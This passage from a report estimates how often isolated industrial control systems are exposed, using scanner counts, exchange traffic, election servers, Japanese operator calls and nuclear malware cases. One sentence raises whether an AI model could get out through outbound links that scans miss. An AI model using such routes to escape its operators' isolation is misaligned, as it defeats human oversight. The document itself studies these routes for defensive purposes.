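Kopriva (2024) compared the totals for industrial devices accessible from the internet from three scanners: Shodan, Censys and the Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit that warns network owners about exposed equipment. The SANS Internet Storm Center, which monitors online attacks, published the comparison as *It appears that the number of industrial devices accessible from the internet*. The table shows his figures for April 2024 beside those that Mladenov and colleagues derived from Censys's data a week later.

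| Scanner | Counted by | Total | What the total includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadowserver | Kopriva | 61,700 | Devices that Shadowserver lists as control systems |
| Shodan | Kopriva | 111,100 | Devices that Shodan labels as control systems |
| Censys | Kopriva | 237,200 | Devices that Censys labels as control systems |
| Censys | Kopriva | 106,200 | The same, limited to six common protocols |
| Censys | Mladenov and colleagues | 139,876 | Hosts using any of 17 protocols |
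| Censys | Mladenov and colleagues | 119,534 | The same, without suspected decoys |

Four of the six totals come from one company's data within about a week, and the highest of these is more than twice the lowest. The totals therefore depend at least as much on how an exposed control system is defined as on which scanner is used. Kopriva considered 237,200 far too high because Censys's label also covered devices that used no common industrial protocol. He estimated the true number at between 61,000 and 111,000.

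The scanners agree fairly well on BACnet but not on Modbus, for which Censys found 54,770 devices, Shodan 33,036 and Shadowserver about 6,300. Shadowserver's low total can't be due to scanning fewer protocols, since *HIGH*, Shadowserver's description of its daily scan, lists 19. Kopriva doesn't explain the gap, but Shadowserver may count a Modbus device only if it identifies itself. Rodda and Mavroudis found that about a fifth do, and a fifth of Shodan's figure is about 6,600, close to Shadowserver's count.

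Decoys, known as honeypots, are another source of disagreement. Censys labeled only 307 of the 106,200 devices (0.3%) as honeypots, and Kopriva suspected that the real number was much higher. A week later, Mladenov and colleagues suspected that 15% of the devices in a larger Censys dataset were honeypots.

Trends in these counts are no more reliable than the totals. In 2021 Kopriva reported about 80,000 devices on Shodan and 74,000 on Censys and thought the number was falling. It rose soon afterwards, and by 2024 both scanners showed about 30,000 more, mostly because they found more Modbus devices. In the United States, Shodan's count fell markedly over the following years, while Shadowserver's fell by only 8% in two years. Scanners also improve, so part of any long-term increase will come from finding devices that were already there. *Online Discoverability and Vulnerabilities of ICS/SCADA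 Devices in the Netherlands* (2020) found that Censys covered four industrial protocols and Shodan 16. A few years later, Mladenov and colleagues could get data on 17 from Censys.

### Traffic at internet exchanges

Researchers can also look for exposed control systems without scanning, by using traffic recorded at an internet exchange, a facility where networks pass traffic to one another. The exchange's operator can record a sample of the packets without sending any. Barbieri, Conti and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the Use of Insecure ICS Protocols via IXP Network Traffic Analysis*, recorded one packet in 4,096 for 31 days at an exchange in north-eastern Italy. After removing traffic from known scanners, they identified 168 hosts that were exchanging industrial messages. Shodan listed 440 industrial hosts on the networks connected to that exchange, but only two of these were among the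 168.

Shodan probably missed the others because a firewall let in only known partners, or because several machines shared one address. It had records of 108 of the 168 hosts, but mostly for ordinary services such as web servers. Those records showed that something was connected at the address, but not that industrial equipment was communicating through it.

Monitoring at the exchange missed nearly all of Shodan's hosts for different reasons. Much traffic never crosses the exchange, and an exposed controller that nobody operates over the internet sends no industrial messages. Barbieri and colleagues calculated that a host sending one packet a minute across the exchange had less than a 1 in 50,000 chance of being missed by their sample. By the same calculation, a host sending one packet an hour had an 83% chance of being missed. Their list may also include some household gadgets, because more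 than half of the traffic used two protocols that such gadgets share with industrial equipment.

The overlap between the two lists can't give a reliable estimate of how many hosts both missed. Biologists estimate animal populations by catching, marking and recapturing animals, and the same method here would multiply the sizes of the two lists and divide by the overlap. That gives 168 × 440 ÷ 2, or about 37,000 hosts in one corner of Italy. This figure is probably far too high, because the method assumes that being on one list doesn't affect the chance of being on the other, whereas a firewall that keeps a host off Shodan's list leaves its traffic visible at the exchange. Even if the assumption held, an overlap of two would make the estimate very imprecise.

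Nawrocki and colleagues had found something similar in six months of traffic at a European internet exchange and on a link between Japan and the United States. At the exchange, 96% of the industrial packets appeared to come from real equipment, while on the Pacific link 98.5% came from scanners and other non-industrial sources. Censys had found none of the control devices that were sending or receiving traffic on the Pacific link, and the researchers think the most likely reason is firewalls that accept connections only from chosen partners. At the exchange, Censys had found 65% of the Siemens devices that were receiving messages but had recognised none of the Modbus or BACnet devices.

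These links are paths because they carry data between a control system and the internet. Most are poorly protected. Barbieri and colleagues found that three quarters of the hosts they studied sent messages without encryption, so anyone along the route could have read or altered them. The two studies are too small and too local to show how many such links exist worldwide, but they do show that a system's absence from Shodan is little evidence that it is isolated.

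### Turning a count into a share

A count of 134,000 would be much more alarming if the world had 200,000 controllers than if it had 200 million. Calculating the share that is exposed requires the number installed, for which there seems to be no reliable figure. Umbelino writes that a total rarely exists even for one country, since most large organisations never finish an inventory of their own equipment.

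Umbelino instead divides the number of exposures by industrial energy use. Bitsight found about 1,100 exposures in Portugal and 2,600 in the United Kingdom. He puts industrial energy use at 86 terawatt-hours in Portugal and 814 in the United Kingdom, which gives 12.8 and 3.2 exposures per terawatt-hour. This ranking depends heavily on the energy figures, since the two countries would be level if British industry used about 200 terawatt-hours. Umbelino acknowledges that the measure also makes countries with heavy industry look less exposed, because a few plants there use a great deal of energy. The measure compares countries and doesn't give the share of controllers that are exposed.

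To see how uncertain that share is, one can try several totals in the formula

share exposed = hosts counted × (1 − share of decoys) ÷ controllers installed.

The totals in this table are invented. The decoy shares are 0%, which applies if Censys has already removed every false host, and 15% and 25%, which Mladenov and colleagues found.

| Controllers installed | No decoys | 15% decoys | 25% decoys |
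|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 13.4% | 11.4% | 10.1% |
| 10 million | 1.3% | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| 100 million | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.10% |

The estimated share varies a hundredfold depending on the figure used for the installed total, but by a quarter at most depending on how many decoys are in the count. Better filtering would therefore make the count more accurate but would hardly improve the estimate of the share. The formula also treats each address as one controller. If a router at each address connected five controllers to the internet, every percentage in the table would be five times as high.

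The result still wouldn't be the failure rate of isolation, which covers only systems believed to be isolated. A scan can count exposed controllers, but it can't show how many controllers exist or which ones their owners believe are isolated. Suppose there are 10 million controllers, owners believe half of them are isolated, and 100,000 are exposed. If owners thought half the exposed controllers were offline, the failure rate from exposure alone would be 50,000 in 5 million, or 1%. If they thought only a tenth were offline, it would be 0.2%.

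### What scans miss

Mladenov and colleagues call their totals a lower bound because they couldn't see into private networks, their data had little on IPv6 (the newer form of internet address), and most scanners skip networks whose owners ask not to be scanned. But the totals also include decoys that their tests missed, so they aren't strictly a lower bound on exposed devices. They are much more clearly a lower bound on control systems with some connection to the internet.

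Some internet providers have too few addresses, so they make many customers share one. An outsider usually can't start a connection to any particular customer on such a network. Mladenov and colleagues suspect this is why they found 4,402 exposed hosts in China, surprisingly few for a country with so much industry. A controller on such a network is not exposed, but it can still send data out.

Scans miss outbound links for the same reason. Umbelino notes that some newer controllers can send their readings straight to a cloud platform. Such a controller starts the connection itself, so it doesn't need to accept incoming connections, and a scanner gets no response. The cloud service can still reply over the connection the controller opened. Scans test only whether an outsider can get in, so an operator can learn almost nothing from a clean result about whether secrets, or an AI model, could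 get out.

Scans also miss paths through the business network. If an intruder could get from an exposed office computer to a dual-homed engineering workstation, as Rodda and Mavroudis describe, a scan would at most record an office computer. A count based on industrial protocols leaves out remote desktops that display a plant's control screen, because the controller behind the screen doesn't respond to the scan. Shodan takes screenshots of such desktops, and its software can pick out the industrial ones.

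Scans occasionally provide clues about how an office and a plant are connected. Mladenov and colleagues found 388 apparently real controllers that shared an address with an email server. When they checked some of these addresses, they found the email and web servers of industrial plants, which suggests that one router was passing outside traffic to both the office and the control equipment. If the router had passed outside traffic only to the email server, the scan would have shown nothing unusual, even if the office and plant networks were just as closely connected.

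Scans also miss USB drives, telephone modems and most of the connections that US government inspectors found between control and business networks.

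## Whether owners of exposed systems knew

Someone has to trace the owner of an exposed system and ask to learn whether they believed it was offline. Researchers came close to this with American election servers in 2018 and 2019, and did it more systematically with Japanese remote-management devices in 2020 and 2021. The Japanese organisations that answered the phone were unaware of 18% of the devices. American officials had publicly denied that such election systems were online, but nobody has published what each county believed.

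### Election servers that officials said were offline

American voting machines usually store votes on memory cards, which poll workers drive to the county election office. Some counties want results sooner, so their machines also send unofficial totals by modem to a server at that office. Election Systems & Software (ES&S), the largest American maker of voting machines, places this server behind a firewall. The county is supposed to connect the server and firewall to the internet only for a few minutes of testing before an election, and then while the results arrive.

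Officials routinely said none of this involved the internet. Jeanette Manfra, the federal official then responsible for the security of voting systems, told Congress in 2017 that voting machines "are not connected to the internet". A spokeswoman for Florida's Department of State used almost the same words in an email that the Miami Herald quoted. In July 2018 ten security specialists, with the consultant Kevin Skoglund as their spokesman, began checking these claims.

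One member of the group came across the internet address of an ES&S firewall in a public document from Rhode Island. Other public documents named the firewall model, the file-transfer program and the VPN software that ES&S used. The group searched Censys's scan records for addresses with this combination and found 35 systems in ten states over the next year. The journalist Kim Zetter reported the findings in Motherboard, Vice's technology site, in August 2019. Nine of the systems were in Wisconsin, seven in Florida and four in Michigan. Rhode Island had only one, but it handled results for the whole state. The group thought a system in Nebraska, where ES&S has its headquarters, and two more in Canada were probably for demonstrations or tests.

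The evidence identifying the systems was good but incomplete. Only about four of the addresses were registered to county governments, and most of the others were registered to internet providers. The group and Motherboard confirmed some of the systems in Wisconsin, Rhode Island and Florida. The unconfirmed ones all appeared to be in counties that used ES&S machines, and some went offline soon after the group reported them. Robert Graham, who wrote a widely used scanning program, checked the method and found it sound. ES&S did not dispute that the firewalls were its own, but said it had no way of knowing. The group's search for equipment from the next two largest manufacturers returned thousands of irrelevant systems because that equipment was less distinctive.

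Monahan, McFadden and Martinez (2020) reported in *Experts find nearly three dozen U.S. voting systems connected to internet* that the systems were in 11 states and the District of Columbia. Their list adds Kentucky, Massachusetts and Mississippi to the earlier one and leaves out Tennessee and Iowa. According to Motherboard, ES&S's modem-equipped machines were in use in 11 states and the District, so the 2020 list may describe where the machines were sold.

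Some systems stayed online all year and others for months. Even those that appeared only around elections usually stayed online for about a month. Because the group began looking in July 2018, it could not tell when the connections had started. Motherboard thought some probably dated back years, to when the county first used modems.

A fair estimate is that roughly a third of ES&S's modem customers had a system online for too long at some point in that year. The number of customers comes from a later dispute over advertising. The U.S. Election Assistance Commission (2020) found that ES&S had marketed a voting machine as fully certified while offering optional modems that the commission had not certified. In April 2020 ES&S wrote about this to all its "applicable modem customers", of whom there were 89, Zetter reported in Politico. If each of the 35 systems belonged to a different customer,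 the share is 39%. The true figure could be lower, because three of the systems were probably for demonstrations and some counties had more than one, or higher, because another election-security expert, Harri Hursti, told Motherboard that the search had missed many systems. The estimate measures how often counties broke the rule about brief connections, whether or not they knew they were doing so.

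### What the vendor's reply leaves standing

In reply, ES&S told Fortune (2019) that its vote-counting machines are never connected to the internet and that its election-management systems, the computers that program those machines, are not permitted online. It told Motherboard that nothing behind the firewall was exposed and that outsiders could not address the management system from the public internet. In a joint statement with the Wisconsin Elections Commission, it said that it advised counties to connect only for testing and elections.

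The claim that the systems were not exposed may well be true. Nobody has shown that an outsider could get through one of the firewalls, though a federal law barred the researchers from probing past them. ES&S says the firewall admits only authenticated machines, lets them reach only the file server, and blocks outbound connections to the internet. But some counties' firewalls may not have worked this well. Seven of the file servers ran a program that its maker had stopped supporting in January 2017, and in 2018 Wisconsin's firewalls went without a critical patch for six months after its release.

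But ES&S had also long insisted that the management systems were air-gapped, and its own description contradicts this. The reporting computer, which adds up the votes, connects through the firewall every few minutes to collect files that have arrived from outside, and it shares a local network with the management system. This is a physical connection, so the arrangement fails even Shirey's loose definition of an air gap and is at best logical isolation. The files also give outside data a path to the reporting computer, although an intruder would need to do more than send an ordinary results file to exploit it.

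By advising counties to connect only briefly, ES&S conceded the researchers' main point, since the systems they found had been online for months. ES&S also told Monahan and colleagues that its systems were not on the "public internet", but at least the firewalls were, because Censys had found them by scanning it. ES&S's *The facts about transmission of unofficial election results* now describes a newer design that sends results over a private mobile network to keep them off the public internet. The company still advises counties to switch on and connect the firewall only for tests and elections.

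### What the officials knew

Skoglund told Motherboard that at least some jurisdictions "were not aware that their systems were online", though he did not say how many. He said that in some cases the vendor had installed everything without oversight, and officials publicly denied that the systems were connected because they didn't know they were.

The officials whose answers are public had made different mistakes. Milwaukee County's elections director told Skoglund she had only just learned that the system should be offline between elections. It had been online since September 2018, and she may still have known that it was connected. The clerk of Waukesha County told Poblete, a reporter for WisPolitics, that reports of her county's voting machines being connected were "incorrect". That sounds like a false belief, but she may have meant only the machines at polling places, or the county may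 already have unplugged its system. A spokesman for the Wisconsin Elections Commission described the transmissions as encrypted phone calls, then conceded that they involved an internet connection. He knew about the modem but had not thought of a mobile network as a route to the internet.

Communications of the ACM describes a similar misunderstanding in an account of Zetter's earlier reporting. After a disputed election in Venango County, Pennsylvania, in 2011, a computer scientist found that a contractor had been logging in to the county's election equipment remotely. Local officials seemed not to realise that a computer can be online without a cable plugged into the wall.

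Warnings did not reliably reach the owners of exposed systems. In August 2018 the researchers reported the addresses to a federally funded centre that passes security warnings to election offices, but they never heard what it did with them. A year later at least 19 of the 35 systems were still online. The researchers also gave the Wisconsin commission's security lead the addresses of systems in six counties. He first told Motherboard that he had advised all six to disconnect, but the commission later told Poblete that he remembered contacting at least one clerk but not which one. ES&S sent out its own advice to unplug in October 2018, but several Wisconsin counties never received it.

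The commission finally phoned all the affected counties, by then seven, the morning after Zetter asked about them. Six unplugged their routers, and Milwaukee did so after a special election. Staff who could unplug a system as soon as someone asked probably did not need the connection, which suggests that they had forgotten or misunderstood it rather than weighed and accepted the risk.

The practice continued after the finding. In January 2020 Skoglund showed Monahan and colleagues three systems that were still online after warnings to officials. The Wisconsin Elections Commission's *Questions About Electronic Voting Equipment Certification* records that the state approved two more modem-capable ES&S systems in September and December 2019. By August 2022, however, 65 of Michigan's 83 counties had stopped sending results by modem, partly because of new federal guidelines and partly because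 AT&T had shut down the older mobile network that the modems used, according to the Washington Examiner's *AT&T shutdown of 3G in Michigan creates election reporting problems* (2022). A Politico survey by Geller that October still found modems in 36 counties across six states, and throughout Rhode Island and Washington, D.C. Votebeat's *Issues with modem-based systems held up election results reporting* (2026) describes them as still common in Wisconsin. None of these counts shows whether counties now disconnect the receiving servers between elections.

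### Phoning the operators in Japan

In *Exposed Infrastructures*, Sasaki, Fujita and colleagues (2022) asked operators directly whether they knew their systems were exposed. They studied remote-management devices, which sit between control equipment and the internet and let staff check or adjust a distant site through a web page. A dam operator might use one to read water levels. The devices are meant to be online, but leaving them open to strangers is a mistake, and 61% of them had no authentication.

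The researchers found 890 devices in Japan by recognising their web pages. They set aside 359 in homes, small solar installations and other places of little importance, which left 531. They identified the operators of 352, mainly from the names, maps and photographs of facilities on the web pages. For 35 of these they found no phone number or ran out of time. Between October 2020 and January 2021 they phoned the operators of the remaining 317, calling one operator 21 times.

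| Result of the calls | Devices | Operators |
|---|---|---|
| The researchers reached the person in charge | 212 | 93 |
| The operator did not know the device | 56 | 41 |
| Nobody could identify or reach the person in charge | 44 | 25 |
| The operator refused the notification | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 317 | 160 |

Some operators had several devices with different results, so the last column adds up to more than 160.

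Sasaki and colleagues give two possible explanations for the 56 unknown devices. The people they phoned may not have known about a device their organisation owned, or the researchers may have called the wrong organisation. Only the first would mean that an owner was unaware of its device, and the researchers do not say how many devices fall under each explanation.

One answer comes closer to an isolation failure than any of the 56. An operator with three devices said it had already restricted who could reach them over the network, but the researchers' scan had found all three, so the restriction was apparently misconfigured without the operator's knowledge. This was one of 93 operators, or 1.1%, with a 95% confidence interval from nearly zero to about 6%.

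Most of the others knew the device was online, and many had reasons for leaving it as it was. The researchers recommended a firewall or VPN that would admit only the operator's staff. Of the 93 operators, 23 had installed one after the call or planned to, and 26 said they couldn't. Of those 26, 18 said their work required the current setup, four had no budget and four had nobody who could set one up. Another 14 decided against it, 12 of them because nothing bad had happened.

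Half of the 93 operators said that they had taken or would take at least one of the four measures the researchers recommended. Follow-up scans found 58% fewer devices where the researchers had reached the person in charge, 23% fewer where they had spoken only to someone on the main phone line, and 13% fewer where they had notified nobody. The contrast is convincing evidence that reaching the right person matters. But the 58% may include devices that were still on the open internet, because the researchers tracked devices partly by the facility names on their web pages. Removing the name was one of the recommended measures, since it makes a device less attractive to attackers, and more operators reported doing that (21) than restricting access (11).

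Phoning still worked much better than email. Sasaki and colleagues cite an earlier email campaign about exposed industrial services and other faults, in which 14% of messages got a human reply and about 18% of the industrial services were fixed. The Wisconsin counties fit this pattern. Most stayed online for a year while the warning stayed with intermediaries, then disconnected as soon as somebody phoned them.

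### Owners whom nobody can reach

Most owners of exposed control systems will never get such a call, because most exposed hosts are on consumer and mobile networks, where the address records often name only the phone company. A researcher can then warn only the phone company, which doesn't run the device and has no authority over its settings. Censys calls this the exposure notification gap in its 2026 report.

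Sasaki and colleagues could trace owners because the devices they studied displayed the names of facilities, but they still couldn't identify the operator of a third of the devices they selected. Owners of ordinary controllers are likely to be harder to trace, because many of these controllers have no web page and communicate only through an industrial protocol. Records also go out of date. During the follow-up scans, 29% of the Japanese devices changed address.

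The gap matters most for owners who don't know their systems are exposed. An owner who deliberately put a controller online can find it without help, but one whose contractor fitted a modem and left no record may depend on an outsider's warning. Exposures that owners don't know about should therefore last longer than others and make up a disproportionate share of those a scan finds.

The same gap biases any survey of owners, because researchers can question only the owners they can trace. If a device's web page names a dam, for example, somebody once took the trouble to set it up. Forgotten devices are probably more common among those whose owners researchers can't trace.

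### How many owners did not know

The Japanese calls give a range for the share of exposures that owners didn't know about or wrongly thought they had closed. Let *w* be the fraction of the 56 unknown devices that really belonged to the organisation on the phone. Leaving out the calls that reached nobody useful, the share of unaware owners, counted by device, is

(56*w* + 3) ÷ (212 + 56*w*),

where the 3 are the devices behind the misconfigured restriction. Counting by operator replaces 56, 3 and 212 with 41, 1 and 93.

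| Unknown devices that belonged to the organisation called | Unaware, by device | Unaware, by operator |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 1% |
| Half | 13% | 19% |
| All | 22% | 31% |

The operator figures are higher because operators who knew about their exposed devices had more of them, an average of 2.3 each against 1.4 for those who didn't. Chance variation could shift the 31% by about eight percentage points either way, which is small compared with the uncertainty about *w*.

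The follow-up scans offer a little evidence on *w*. The number of devices fell by 23% where the researchers never reached the person in charge, ten points more than where nobody had called. If all those calls had gone to the wrong organisation, they should have made no difference. But the extra ten points amount to only about ten devices, which could all be among the 44 where the organisation was right and the responsible person was missing. So *w* could be anywhere between zero and one.

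Based on the middle of the table, owners were unaware of about 15% of exposures of this kind, with a plausible range from 1% to 30%. This estimate is a judgement that assumes the devices whose operators the researchers never questioned resemble the rest. Without that assumption, owners could have been unaware of as many as 61%, because only 209 of the 531 selected devices had someone who confirmed knowing about them and was not mistaken about their protection.

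The share of owners who didn't know is probably higher than 15% for control systems that nobody meant to put online. The Japanese devices were built for remote access and their operators used them that way, so most had good reason to know they were online. The election servers are closer to such unintended connections because officials said they were offline, and the quick disconnections in Wisconsin suggest that misunderstanding was common there. But the published answers come from too few counties to estimate the share, and some of those officials knew about the modem and were wrong about the network behind it.

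The earlier invented example, with 5 million controllers believed isolated and 100,000 exposed, shows how the share of exposures unknown to owners affects the failure rate. If owners were unaware of 15% of those exposures, the failure rate from exposure alone would be 15,000 in 5 million, or 0.3%. If they were unaware of 1%, it would be 0.02%, and if they were unaware of 30%, it would be 0.6%.

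## Nuclear plants

Nuclear power has the strongest claim to true air gaps of any civil industry. Many plants date from the 1960s to the 1980s and run largely on hard-wired equipment that is older than computer networks (Baylon, Brunt and Livingstone, *Cyber Security at Civil Nuclear Facilities*, 2015). Byres argued in *Communications of the ACM* that air gaps don't last in ordinary plants, but he made an exception for reactor controls, though only on hearsay. The public record partly supports him. Malware has reached computers inside at least two nuclear power plants since 2003, and there is no evidence in either case that it affected reactor controls. But plants disclose so little that nobody can tell from the known cases how many have a connection their operators don't know about.

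### Davis-Besse

On 25 January 2003 a worm called Slammer got into the network of Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio, and disabled two systems that operators use to monitor the reactor. A worm is malware that copies itself from machine to machine without anyone opening a file. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the country's reactors, traced the worm's route in an information notice to their operators (NRC, 2003).

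Slammer exploited a flaw in SQL Server 2000, a Microsoft database program. An infected server sent 376-byte packets to port 1434 at random internet addresses, and any vulnerable server that received one began doing the same. The plant's owner, FirstEnergy, had a firewall between its corporate network and the outside world that blocked this port, which should have kept Slammer out.

A consultant who supplied a program running on one of FirstEnergy's servers had a T1 line, a leased telephone circuit for data, that bypassed the firewall and connected directly to the corporate network. Slammer infected a server at the consultant's company and spread over the T1 line into the corporate network. It then reached the plant network, because FirstEnergy had no firewall between the two. The worm produced so much traffic that the plant's computers could no longer communicate with one another.

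The network slowed down during the morning. By 4:50 p.m. the operators had lost the safety parameter display system, which collects readings from the coolant systems, temperature sensors and radiation detectors. It was down for 4 hours and 50 minutes. By 5:13 p.m. they had also lost the plant process computer, which was down for 6 hours and 9 minutes. Slammer existed only in a server's memory, so staff removed it by shutting the server down. They then installed a patch that Microsoft had released six months earlier, which the plant's computer engineers had not known about.

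Plant staff had believed that a firewall protected their network, according to OODA Loop (2003), which summarised the first press report of the infection. Davis-Besse had logical isolation at best, since FirstEnergy had deliberately joined the plant and corporate networks and relied on the firewall to keep outsiders out of both. The T1 line was an isolation failure in the strict sense, because the people relying on the firewall did not know about it, although the consultant did.

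The NRC had warned operators about this kind of connection in a security order of February 2002. FirstEnergy's IT staff dealt with the order but did not tell the plant's computer engineers, who were responsible for the T1 line (Poulsen, 2003, *US warns nuke plants of worm threat*). The NRC's notice does not give the line's installation date, but Representative Edward Markey took the notice to mean that the line was already there when the order arrived. If Markey (2003) was right, the path stayed open for at least 11 months after the warning.

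The worm did not endanger the reactor, which contained no fuel and had been out of operation since early 2002, when workers found a hole in the lid of its vessel. The safety display also had an analog backup, which the worm could not infect. According to the notice, the worm did not affect the plant's control and protection functions. A running plant would have had further protection, because NRC rules require safety-related systems either to be isolated or to only send data to other systems, as the agency explained in a press release four days after the notice (NRC, 2003).

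This result fits Byres's belief about reactor controls but doesn't prove it, because Slammer could infect only machines that ran a particular Microsoft program. A safety system without that program would have escaped infection even if it was connected directly to the corporate network, although the flood of traffic might still have disturbed it.

Markey disputed the claim that the two lost systems had no bearing on safety. In a letter to the NRC, he asked whether regulators had introduced the safety display because monitoring equipment failed during the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, and what would have happened if the reactor had been running. The NRC acknowledged that losing the displays had burdened the operators. A crew at a running plant would still have had the analog backup, so the loss would probably have made their work harder and left them less margin for error.

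The public first learned about the infection in August 2003, when the security news site SecurityFocus published Poulsen's story. He reported that an industry advisory had circulated in March and that a FirstEnergy official had emailed the NRC in April. According to CBS News, the NRC had first heard of the infection "through the grapevine". The agency issued its notice seven months after the event and told Markey that FirstEnergy had not violated NRC requirements. If an infection like this broke no rule, other plants may have had similar ones without the public hearing about them.

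### Gundremmingen and Kudankulam

In April 2016 the German utility RWE announced that it had found malware at its Gundremmingen plant, northwest of Munich. The infected computer system was in Unit B. *German nuclear plant infected with computer viruses, operator says* (Steitz and Auchard, 2016) reports that RWE had refitted the system in 2008 with software for displaying data about the equipment that moves nuclear fuel rods. ITPro's *German nuclear power plant finds malware on its systems* adds that RWE found malware on 18 removable drives, mostly USB sticks, and on computers kept separate from the plant's operating systems.

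The two programs RWE named, Conficker and Ramnit, were common and had spread around the world. Conficker, from 2008, collects login names and financial data, and Ramnit, from 2010, gives its makers remote access to steal data. BBC's *German nuclear plant hit by computer viruses* reports RWE's argument that neither could activate, update itself or steal anything because the infected systems were isolated from the internet. A plant spokesman said the systems controlling the nuclear process are analog, according to Trend Micro's *Malware Discovered in German Nuclear Power Plant*.

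RWE's argument is reasonable for these two programs. Ferguson made essentially the same argument against Byres, that an air gap doesn't keep all malware out but does stop it from receiving further instructions. The argument would not apply to malware such as Stuxnet, which carried its instructions with it. The infection also shows that outside data could reach a computer associated with fuel handling, and RWE did not know how the malware got there.

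The malware at Gundremmingen most likely arrived on the infected USB sticks. The case is clearly a crossing, but it may not be an isolation failure. If staff routinely used the sticks, the operator knew about the path and misjudged only what might come through it.

The malware may have been at Gundremmingen for years before the plant found it. In their motion in the Bavarian parliament, *Bericht über die IT-Sicherheit im AKW Gundremmingen*, Magerl, Mütze and Steinberger (2016) asked the state government when each machine had become infected and why the plant found the malware only during an overhaul. Conficker was then about eight years old and Ramnit about six, so neither infection could be older than that. By 2016 ordinary antivirus software could recognise both, so either the infection was recent or nobody had scanned the system properly for a long time.

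In late October 2019, reports spread online that spying software had infected the Kudankulam nuclear plant, on the southern tip of India. On 29 October a plant official denied it, saying that the plant's control systems were not connected to the internet or any outside network and that a cyber attack on them was impossible. The next day the plant's owner, the state-run Nuclear Power Corporation of India, confirmed that there was malware in its system. India's national computer emergency team had noticed it on 4 September, eight weeks earlier.

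The corporation said that the infected computer was on an administrative network with internet access, that this network was isolated from the critical internal one, and that an investigation had found the plant's systems unaffected. This is consistent with the earlier statement, which was about control systems. The denial gave the public a false impression of what had happened, but the official may have been right about the isolation.

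Nobody has shown that the malware reached the control network, so the case partly supports the operator. That support is limited because the investigators worked for the government department that oversees the plant, and because malware designed to spy on an office computer may never have tried to go further. The case doesn't justify the claim that an attack was impossible.

### Interviews with people in the industry

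In a study for Chatham House, a London think tank, Baylon and colleagues examined the nuclear industry's belief that its plants are air-gapped. Over 18 months in 2014 and 2015, they interviewed 30 specialists from several countries and held three workshops. They concluded that the air gap is a "pervading myth", because many plants now have some internet connection and a number of staff don't realise it.

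Some of these connections are deliberate. As in other industries, head offices and equipment makers want data from the plant, and nuclear regulators may also need it quickly if something goes wrong. Many plants send this data through one-way diodes, but others rely on a firewall or a VPN. The interviewees said that some countries let manufacturers connect remotely to the digital systems that shut a reactor down in an emergency, a practice the American rule on safety systems appears to forbid.

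Other connections exist without managers knowing about them. A contractor may set up a wireless network in an office for convenience, or add a router for a single job and forget to remove it. A contractor may also replace a worn part with one with the same serial number, not realising that the manufacturer has since added Wi-Fi. Baylon and colleagues write that network diagrams of nuclear plants are frequently wrong for these reasons.

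The study explains well how unknown paths could arise, but it is weak evidence of how many exist. Only five of the 30 interviewees worked, or had recently worked, at a nuclear plant or for a company that owned one. Most of the others were consultants, officials, researchers or employees of security companies and equipment makers, and four came from the same EU agency. The interviewees are anonymous, and Baylon and colleagues don't report how many of them had personally found an unknown connection, or at how many plants.

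Some of the statements are also hard to interpret. A director at a security company said researchers had used Shodan to find "all of the nuclear plants in France that are connected to the internet". This could mean every French plant was connected, or only that they had found the ones that were. Baylon and colleagues suggest matching Shodan's map locations with those of known plants, but the location of an internet address is often imprecise, and a match might be an office computer or equipment at a neighbouring business.

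A recently retired shift manager who had worked at two American plants gave the most useful testimony. The manager said engineers there regularly plugged their own laptops into controllers to run tests. The tests could take ten hours, and the manager had seen other people start up the unattended laptops and log in to their email. The manager also described a case, apparently well known in the industry, in which an engineer infected a turbine's controller while copying data from it with a portable drive. The turbine ran too fast until a fail-safe stopped it. The account of the laptops is first-hand, but the turbine story has no date or place, so it can't be checked.

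Part of the disagreement comes from how people use the term "air-gapped". Baylon and colleagues found that people increasingly apply it to plants that have a one-way connection to the outside. An operator who uses the term this way may still understand correctly how the plant is connected.

Baylon and colleagues' study also needs fact-checking, because it gives two conflicting versions of how the Slammer worm reached the Davis-Besse plant. One matches the NRC's account, in which the worm came through a consultant's network. In the other, an engineer connected an infected laptop from home through a VPN, but the NRC's notice mentions neither a laptop nor a VPN.

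*Cyber Insurance for Civil Nuclear Facilities* (Leverett, 2019), a Chatham House paper, stresses that an air gap in an industrial system needs continual maintenance. Nuclear Engineering International's *Playing catch up on cyber safety* reports that small modular reactors, which manufacturers plan to build in larger numbers than traditional ones, can't have complete air gaps because their operators need remote access.

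### The missing checks at Sellafield

Outsiders usually have to rely on the operator's claim that a nuclear site is isolated, and that claim is only as reliable as the operator's checks. In October 2024 a London court fined Sellafield Ltd, which runs Europe's largest nuclear site, £332,500 for neglecting such checks. The site, in north-west England, stores plutonium and radioactive waste but no longer has a working reactor.

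Sellafield Ltd pleaded guilty to three offences, listed in the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Sellafield Ltd fined £332,500 for cyber security shortfalls* (2024). It had not adequately protected sensitive nuclear information on its IT network. Its security plan also required an authorised outside specialist to test its IT systems and its control systems every year, and it had failed to arrange either set of tests. The regulator found that Sellafield's poor performance had lasted from 2019 to 2023, despite the regulator's interventions.

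Martin reports in *Sellafield, UK's largest nuclear site, fined £330,000 for cybersecurity failings* that the company had assured the regulator that the annual checks had taken place. Anyone who used such assurances to estimate how reliable isolation is would have counted Sellafield as a site that had passed.

The case doesn't show that Sellafield's control systems had an unknown connection. The regulator found no evidence that anyone had exploited the weaknesses. The Guardian reported that groups linked to Russia and China had broken in, but the company and the British government denied it. The regulator reported improvements under new leadership in the year before the fine.

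### Known crossings per reactor-year

The public cases allow a rough estimate of how often malware gets into a nuclear power plant. The estimate should count only cases in which malware reached the plant's own systems, not just the operator's business network.

| Case | What the malware reached | Counted as a crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Davis-Besse, 2003 | The plant network and two monitoring systems | Yes |
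| Bushehr, Iran, about 2010 | Computers at the plant | Only in the broad count |
| Unnamed Russian plant, about 2010 | The plant's internal network | Only in the broad count |
| Korea Hydro and Nuclear Power, 2014 | The company's commercial network | No |
| Gundremmingen, 2016 | A system for fuel-handling data | Yes |
| Kudankulam, 2019 | A computer on the administrative network | No |

Both doubtful cases involve Stuxnet and come from Baylon and colleagues' list of incidents. Bushehr was not yet generating electricity in 2010. The evidence for the Russian case is a remark by Eugene Kaspersky, the head of an antivirus company, that a friend at the plant had told him about it. The friend described the infected network as air-gapped.

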